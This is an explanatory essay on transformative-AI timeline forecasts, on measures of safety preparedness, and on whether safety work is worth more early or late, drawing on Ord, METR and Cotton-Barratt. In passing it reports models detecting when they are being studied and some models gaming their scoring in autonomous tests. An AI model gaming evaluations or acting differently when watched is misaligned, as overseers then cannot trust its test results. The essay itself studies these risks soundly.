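# Preparing for transformative AI when it may come soon: what AI safety researchers have learned about acting early and waiting

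## What are short AI timelines, and how far does preparation lag?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability. People who work on the risks of AI mostly care about transformative AI, which is AI that could change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress or by taking over if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Others forecast artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A person has "short timelines" if they think such systems have a substantial chance of arriving within a few years.

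These dates matter because research fields, laws and treaties take years to build, and many researchers fear that transformative AI will arrive before these are ready. That fear depends on two claims, that the technology is coming soon and that preparation is going slowly. The claims need separate treatment because they rest on different kinds of evidence.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

A probability distribution describes a forecaster's beliefs better than the single year forecasters often give. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast and dangerous AI progress. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks"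 was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The same forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the present American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. A minister who heard only "about four years" would miss most of this, including the 10% chances of arrival within a year and of a wait beyond 25 years.

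Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo uses a different milestone, which may explain some of the eight-year gap between their medians. Ord argues for a wide interval because well-informed people still disagree, and a narrow forecast amounts to near-certainty that one's equally informed peers are wrong. That seems right, though it gives little reason to choose one median over another.

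Ord's distribution also resolves some of the public disagreement about timelines. If one person warns that AI could transform the world in a few years and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are correct under this distribution.

### How "short" changed its meaning

Older writing about short timelines can mislead because the term's meaning has changed. Helen Toner (2025) wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that before ChatGPT, proponents of short timelines typically meant that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. Opponents replied that nothing suggested it would come within 30. As late as 2016, Toner notes, an author spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. When people in that period argued for acting on short timelines, they meant starting early on work that would take decades.

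By 2025, a "long" timeline often meant 10 or 20 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay. The shift may be less widespread than it looks from inside the field. A reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes".

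### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during 2026, and the revisions show how such dates come about. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new method built on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, which gives

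months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody measures well. It moves to about May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2, the top of the range in a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, and to autumn 2027 with a value of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought its own figures were too low, and the forecasters thought the staff's answers were probably too high. Halstead also thought the fuller model's forecast too confident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

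In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. This would be an early form of automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the work of developing better ones.

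Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had previously given a 50% chance of one by the end of 2028. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but still put the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrow of government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called his view an outlier and said the consensus among people who fear such outcomes was that they were a few years away.

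The table sets these beside slower forecasts. Several of the slower ones predate METR's November findings.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
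| Zvi Mowshowitz | The same | Under 50% for 2027; a surprise if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | Zvi |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does | Median 2032 | Forethought |
| Metaculus | What the site calls the "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus question list, July 2026 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 | Forethought |
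| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought |

The rows give forecasts of different events. An AI that replaces a company's researchers might exist well before AI has automated every remote job, so the forecasts of 2027 and 2045 disagree less than they seem to. Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", four years earlier than its date for the other question. Since August, AI Futures has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary pause that delayed AI would not prove its forecast wrong.

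### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

Much of the argument for short timelines has rested on a single chart from METR, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that it works unattended for two hours.

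METR's January 2026 table put the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. If that rate continues, AI will soon be able to complete tasks that take people weeks, and then months.

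In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, so METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails to estimate it. When a model completes nearly every task, its time horizon lies beyond the range of the data, and the true figure might be 20 hours or 100.

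METR has since extended the set with new evaluations, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, these include far longer and more open-ended tasks. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite. The new tasks also revealed a weakness that the old ones could not. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

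METR's time horizons also depend on a statistical assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, so forecasters should consider which part of the chart they are extrapolating from.

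### How far along is preparation?

Preparedness has no measure equivalent to the time horizon used for AI capabilities, but there are partial measures, the simplest being the number of people working on AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total grew about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years. Commenters thought the count was significantly too low because it omits dozens of organisations that do some safety work, and the author agreed to add the ones they named. The count also misses researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

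The number of people working on AI safety doubles every two years, while the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. The difference between these rates doesn't measure how far preparation lags, because there is no reason to think that safety staff must double each time task length does. Headcount also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

A second measure looks at the companies. The newest independent grading of their safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest marks came under "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google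 DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. (The institute's written summary puts the best grade at C-, but its table of grades does not.)

The change in grades since the December 2025 edition is better evidence of lag than the grades themselves. Of the eight companies in both editions, four received lower grades, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of the decline, but they cannot explain the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared agreed danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) inferred that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

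The index has limitations, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. It relies mainly on what companies publish, so a secretive company and a careless one can look alike. The graders had to take official statements as true and could not see how well companies protect their models from theft. Their evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two months before METR's staff began work inside Anthropic. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and a panel with other priorities might weight the indicators differently.

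*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest assessment, produced with over 100 experts under a mandate from the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report found that companies' safety commitments had expanded over the year, but testing before release was getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being studied. Bengio, who chairs the report, told Transformer that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks. He gave the example of hacking, where language models' ability to help attackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that responsible AI benchmarks, company policies and government institutes had all increased, but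 more slowly than deployment. These are informed judgements, but they don't establish whether safeguards are six months or ten years behind.

### The case that the lag is overstated

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions whether AI is advancing as fast as well-known forecasts predict. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real research is messier. The length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's actual work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, there is more time to prepare than the chart suggests. However, his data leave out Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail and is where METR reports the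 acceleration.

METR's finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR also noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Even a real speed-up would not necessarily lead to runaway progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that coding may not be what holds AI research back. Choosing experiments and inventing new architectures may matter more, and current systems have not shown that they can do either.

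In December the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave when they act autonomously, and some of its results on safeguards are encouraging. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its scoring in 0.8% of tests, against 62.8% for Google DeepMind's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. At those two companies, greater capability has not brought worse behaviour on this test. But the test has only 25 scenarios, and the tracker's results also show that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

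The most fundamental objection is that nobody can say preparation lags without knowing how much is enough, and nobody knows that. Eleven hundred people could be plenty or far too few, depending on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

These points seriously weaken confident claims about 2027 and cast doubt on any estimate of the lag's size. They weaken the evidence about companies less, because the withdrawn pledges do not depend on METR's chart or on anyone's median forecast. Judged by the developers' own pledges, preparation went backwards in the first half of 2026 while capabilities rose.

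### The decisions that depend on it

A 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, which is about Ord's figure, does not by itself determine what to do. A researcher choosing a project also needs to know how likely it is to mature in time, and Ord suggests giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would warrant. A funder also has to guess how much money others will bring later, since a grant may count for more while the field is small. A legislator has little evidence to act on now, and the evidence may become convincing only when there is little time left to write a law. Whether to slow development down is a separate decision, because a pause has its own downsides and may do more good at one stage of development than at another. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 can therefore consistently want more safety research today, rules next year and no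 pause yet.

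## Is work to reduce a risk worth more early or late?

The value of an hour's work on a distant danger depends greatly on when someone does it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) examined which kinds of work are best done early and which late, using AI as his main example of an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Ord found one general reason to wait and four to start early, and the balance between them depends on the kind of work.

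### The reason to wait

The further away a risk is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Ord called this nearsightedness. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had chosen a minor part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work without her. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

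The history of AI since then supports the point. Ord noted in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that nine years earlier there were no large language models or transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A safety researcher in 2014 had to guess what kind of system would need making safe, and could easily have guessed wrong.

### Four reasons to start early

Work that changes the direction of a whole effort is worth more early, because all the later work benefits. Ord called this course setting. His example was a community that trains specialists against one risk when it should be building more general skills. The sooner someone notices the mistake, the fewer careers are wasted. He counted his own essay as course setting.

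Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Someone who earns a degree at 20 has longer to use it than someone who earns it at 50. Political influence counts too, and so does anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Ord thought recruitment could do much better, because recruits bring in others. He wrote that an hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart, and that growth slows once the easiest recruits have joined.

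The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another and that extra people cannot speed up. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Deep research may be similar, in which case it needs an early start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead.

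### General resources first, direct research later

Money, influence and committed supporters keep most of their value if the danger differs from what people expected, but a technical solution to one specific problem may lose nearly all of its value. Ord therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on building resources, improving their abilities and choosing a direction. They would do most direct research on specific risks in the decades after that, leaving enough time for any steps that have to happen in order.

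Ord suggested that specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. If both figures take later research as their unit, an hour of early growth work is worth at least a hundred hours of early research. Ord presented these figures as plausible guesses and gave no data for them, but early work on growth or direction would still rank above early research if the gap were much smaller.

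Ord also made exceptions for early research that helps to establish whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject, or gives donors and recruits something concrete to support. One reader went further on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research. These exceptions weaken Ord's advice more than he allowed. If a movement needs good research to grow, then research is partly growth work, and the movement can't leave all of it until later.

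### A simple model of acting now or waiting

A small calculation shows how much the choice depends on timelines. Suppose that a piece of work is worth *a* if someone does it now. Done later, with a better idea of what matters, it would be worth *b*. The later work counts only if transformative AI has not arrived first, and the chance that it has arrived is *p*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × *b* on average, so acting now is better when

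*p* > 1 − *a*/*b*.

The table gives this threshold for three values of *a*/*b*. The last two columns show how long a delay would have to be to carry that much risk, based on Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts in *Broad Timelines*. The two forecasts use somewhat different milestones.

| Value now as a share of later value (*a*/*b*) | Act now if the chance of arrival during the delay is above | Delay on Ord's forecast | Delay on Kokotajlo's forecast |
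|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | about 100 years | about 25 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5 years | 1 to 3 years |

If early work is worth only a tenth as much as later work, as Ord guessed in 2014, almost any realistic delay is worth it. But if being early would reduce the work's value by only a fifth, even a five-year delay is too long on his own forecast.

The ratio also depends on the length of the delay, however, because a researcher learns more in 20 years than in two. Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's factor of ten builds up steadily over 25 years. Each year of waiting then adds about 10% to the value of the work, and waiting one more year is worthwhile as long as the chance of AI arriving in that year is below about 9%. Ord's forecast of a 20% chance over five years comes to roughly 4% a year, and Kokotajlo's 50% over four years to about 16%. Even if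 they agreed about nearsightedness, Ord should still wait and Kokotajlo should start, purely because their timelines differ. The 9% threshold shouldn't be given much weight, because knowledge about AI has come in bursts rather than steadily.

The model leaves out several things that matter, including learning by doing. Another point from the 2014 discussion was that concrete research teaches things that abstract planning cannot. Part of the later value *b* may exist only because somebody did clumsy work earlier, so a field that waits for better information may never get it.

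Diminishing returns also favour acting now. The first researcher on a problem usually achieves more per hour than the thousandth, and later work will probably add to a larger body of existing work. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* argues that only people working now can act against a risk that comes soon, while others can deal with later risks. Later models of the question made diminishing returns central. Ord gave them more weight in 2026 than in 2014, writing in *Broad Timelines* that safety and governance work is likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of a project finishing too late.

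The inequality also assumes that work done now produces results before AI arrives, but growth work often takes years to do so. If recruiting people now is worth ten times as much as later research, then *a*/*b* is 10 and the formula favours acting now whatever the value of *p*. Yet a movement that needs ten years to mature would be of little use if AI came in three. Ord considered this problem for his own writing. A book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he gave a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

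### Work that cannot be compressed

Serial depth can overturn the calculation. Suppose that a theory of safe AI needs four ideas, each building on the one before and each taking five years to mature. The field then needs 20 years, so if it starts 15 years before AI arrives, it won't finish in time even with ten times as many people. Better aim doesn't help researchers who start too late to finish, so *b* falls to zero while AI is still years away.

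Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early version of this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (2013). "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky thought that friendly AI depended on mathematical insight, while dangerous AI could come from assembling many pieces and adding computing power, so more people and money would speed up dangerous AI more than friendly AI. He concluded that slower economic growth might be good news, and said he would rather dangerous AI were due in 2055 than in 2035.

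Yudkowsky's readers raised good objections to his argument. One thought it depended on a long list of separate claims and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps. Another reader pointed out that semiconductor research already had plenty of money and safety research had very little, so chip-making was more likely to have reached the point where only time would help. A discussion titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject Yudkowsky's premise.

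Trammell (2026) argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models wrongly assume that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers could make a robot factory twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and then test them. AI research has similar limits. Some experiments require computations that must run in sequence, and a million AI researchers would waste much of their effort unless they could divide up the work and learn from one another.

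Some people hope to leave safety research until AI systems can do most of it. Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than humans, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every result, so a late burst of safety work might achieve more than past experience suggests. But its effect would still be limited. If safety work has more serial steps than the work of making AI more capable, automation would widen the gap between them. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far such work can run in parallel. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping. A similar test on safety problems would give direct evidence on the effect Ord was least sure about.

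### Option value, and two kinds of irreversibility

Economists have a more general theory of when to wait. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions. *The Effects of Irreversibilities on the Optimal Timing of Pollution Control Policies* describes Arrow and Fisher's case, a choice between developing land and preserving it. The owner can wait and still build next year, but cannot restore the land after building. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 textbook on investment under uncertainty. A firm that invests gives up the option of waiting to learn more, and should count that as a cost.

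Suppose a safeguard costs $40 and saves $100 if a danger is real, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Installing the safeguard now gains $10 on average, which is half of $100 minus the $40 cost. If a test next year will show whether the danger is real, someone who waits for the result pays the $40 only if the safeguard is needed. Waiting then gains $30 on average, which is half of $60, so it is better than installing the safeguard now, even though that would also be profitable.

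Delay can be irreversible too. Let *q* be the chance that the danger, if real, strikes before the test result arrives. Waiting is then worth 30 × (1 − *q*), and acting now is better once *q* exceeds two-thirds. If the owner could recover 30 of the cost whenever the danger proved unreal, acting now would be worth 25 on average and would be better once *q* exceeded one-sixth. The case for taking a precaution early is therefore much stronger when the precaution is easy to undo.

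Climate economists have studied these opposing effects for decades. In the model of *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), the prospect of irreversible climate change adds to the value of early action, while irreversible spending on cleaner technology reduces it. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* similarly finds that the sunk costs of a policy favour acting later and the sunk costs of environmental damage favour acting sooner. The theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Larry Epstein in 1980, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, showed that even irreversible emissions do not always justify tighter controls today; whether they do depends on how costs and damages rise.

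For AI, this favours starting work that is easy to stop. A researcher can change projects and lose only the time already spent, while a law or a new agency is harder to undo. An AI takeover might be impossible to reverse. Waiting has option value only if it brings useful information. Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about timelines will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If he is right, there is little point in waiting to learn the date. By waiting, researchers might still learn what dangerous systems look like and which safeguards work on them, which is the kind of information that nearsightedness makes hard to get early.

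### How Ord's advice has held up

Ord took his 2014 dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the leading AI researchers surveyed was 2050. Ord inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In 2026, his own median date for transformative AI was 2038, so his central date had hardly moved, although the milestones differ. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

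Even if those dates are right, the essay no longer supports postponing research. Ord recommended a decade of building resources followed by more direct research, and that decade ended in 2024. The essay's more serious weakness is that Ord reasoned from median dates and did not separately consider the chance that AI would come much sooner.

Ord's case for growth has fared better. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing *Broad Timelines*, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Giving What We Can, a charity Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage large donations, has more than 10,000 members. Both are successes, and projects that grew for a while and then collapsed are harder to list. The growth in AI safety staff is less selective evidence. At about 40% a year, the field multiplies tenfold in seven years, which makes Ord's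 factor of ten look reasonable. But early recruiters deserve credit only for people who would not have joined anyway, and ChatGPT probably brought in many of the new staff.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the EA Forum, brought back Ord's essay after nearly twelve years and asked whether the movement had allocated its resources well since. He polled readers on whether it should have put more into community growth at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had repeatedly drained its best sources of growth, though he was wary of being too confident because the movement had been a marked success. A second wanted more support for groups that persuade students to choose careers with a social purpose. A third said her answer rested largely on her view that people with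 short AI timelines dominate the discussion more than they should. Three comments from people who stayed in the movement cannot show whether it chose well, but they suggest that the disagreement is still partly about timelines, as it would be in the simple model.

### MIRI and research that ran out of time

MIRI offers a longer test, because it has worked on AI alignment since about 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, then concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment from 2013, which is close to the order Ord recommended. In 2017 it began a new research programme with more engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that the programme had "largely failed".

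In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hope for agreements between governments. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

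MIRI's timelines made its problem worse. In autumn 2023, a poll of most of its researchers found that the median respondent expected AGI in nine years. Research that needs several successive breakthroughs might take longer than that, however well funded it is. MIRI continued some research but doubted that it would succeed unless policy delayed AGI. The simple model treats the arrival date as fixed, but MIRI was now trying to push it back, which would make everyone's later research more valuable.

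MIRI's experience does not show whether it started research too late or too early. If alignment needs decades of successive insights, MIRI and others should have started sooner. But work begun in 2013, before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like, may have suffered from the nearsightedness Ord described. MIRI's complaint that most of the field worked on problems other than the core difficulties fits either explanation.

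Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, also disagreed with the institute's judgement in the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that the institute should focus on work that supports regulation, such as safety standards. A reader thought that someone might still solve the technical problem within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had attempted original approaches, many with similar assumptions, and added that progress in science has sometimes come suddenly after long confusion.

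Ord wanted people to build general resources early, including political influence. Until 2023, MIRI aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work. Starting on policy earlier might have given it more influence by 2024. But MIRI credits much of policymakers' new interest to ChatGPT and to the public warnings from leading AI scientists in 2023, so the same effort in 2014 might have achieved very little.

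## Should plans aim at early arrival or at the most likely date?

People working on AI risk have to choose which arrival date to prepare for. One reason to prepare for an early date rather than the most likely one is that if AI arrives early, few people will have had time to make it safe, so each person's work on that possibility counts for more. Several researchers have tried to calculate whether this makes up for early arrival being less likely.

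### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, distinguished between roughly human-level AGI arriving "soon", within 20 years (by 2035), and "later", in the 50 years after that. He left out longer timelines because work done now would probably matter less in them.

The model starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of making AI safe. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. Suppose the answer is equally likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years, between 200 and 400, and so on through each doubling. Every doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which means that the chance rises with the logarithm of the work. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth a hundred times more when the total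 is 100 than when it is 10,000. In general, when the total is *x*, one more unit of work has a value proportional to 1/*x*. This gives

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = [*p*(S) ÷ *p*(L)] × [*n*(S) ÷ *n*(L)] × [*r*(L) ÷ *r*(S)].

Here S and L stand for soon and later, and *p* is the probability of each case. The variable *n* is how relevant today's work is to each case, which accounts for Ord's nearsightedness. The variable *r* is the total work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. Its ratio is inverted because each extra unit of work is worth less when others do more.

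Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt estimates of these ratios and of another he needed for a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

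Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. By this estimate, an hour preparing for early arrival was worth about three hours preparing for later arrival, even though the typical respondent thought later arrival more than four times as likely.

That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anyone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, a permanent 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives. That increase takes less effort on the problem that has had less work so far, so the probability ratio is multiplied by the ratio of past work. The medians give 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes later-focused work about one and a half times as valuable.

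Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. From the difference, he concluded that people preparing for later arrival should mainly try to attract others to the problem, while direct research is worth relatively more when it targets early arrival.

### How far to trust the numbers

Three of the four medians come from only five people each, all at one institute, who had not discussed the questions first. Combining the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Probably nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

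The result depends as much on the assumption of logarithmic returns as on the estimates, as Cotton-Barratt also warned. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of the work, tenfold crowding would divide the value of an extra unit by about 3.2 rather than 10, and the overall ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 1. With no diminishing returns, the ratio would be 0.33, making work focused on later scenarios three times as valuable. The case for focusing on early scenarios therefore depends on the first researchers achieving far more per hour than those who join a crowded field.

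Uncertainty about how much others will work on a problem can make extra work on it more valuable than the average forecast suggests. Suppose the total work, *r*, is equally likely to be 10 researcher-years or 1,000. The average is 505, but an extra researcher-year is worth about 25 times more than that average suggests, because almost all its value comes from the case where the total is only 10. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt preferred to average 1/*r* rather than *r*. A planner who assumes a typical amount of help from others will undervalue work on a problem that others might neglect.

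The probability ratio of 0.22 now looks too low. It implies about an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2035, provided that it arrives within the 70 years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, three years outside the "soon" window, and his timelines are longer than those of many specialists. His milestone is also, if anything, harder to reach than roughly human-level AI. On present forecasts, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave early arrival too little weight. A higher weight would have strengthened his case for preparing for it.

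### The model with current forecasts

Cotton-Barratt called his 20-year boundary somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it. For Kokotajlo, a natural boundary is January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends. The forecast in *Broad Timelines* gave a 28% chance of arrival before then and 72% after, so the ratio of early to late is 0.39. Ord gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, so a five-year boundary makes his ratio 0.25.

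The other inputs are assumptions. The table uses the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance, and two values for how much more work will have gone into the problem if AI comes later. One of these, ten, is the 2015 median, but it applied to a "later" period that was then 20 years away. At the field's recent growth rate, a doubling takes about two years and a tenfold increase about seven.

| Forecast | Probability ratio | Result if later arrival allows 10 times the work | Result if it allows twice the work |
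|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Ord, 2026 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

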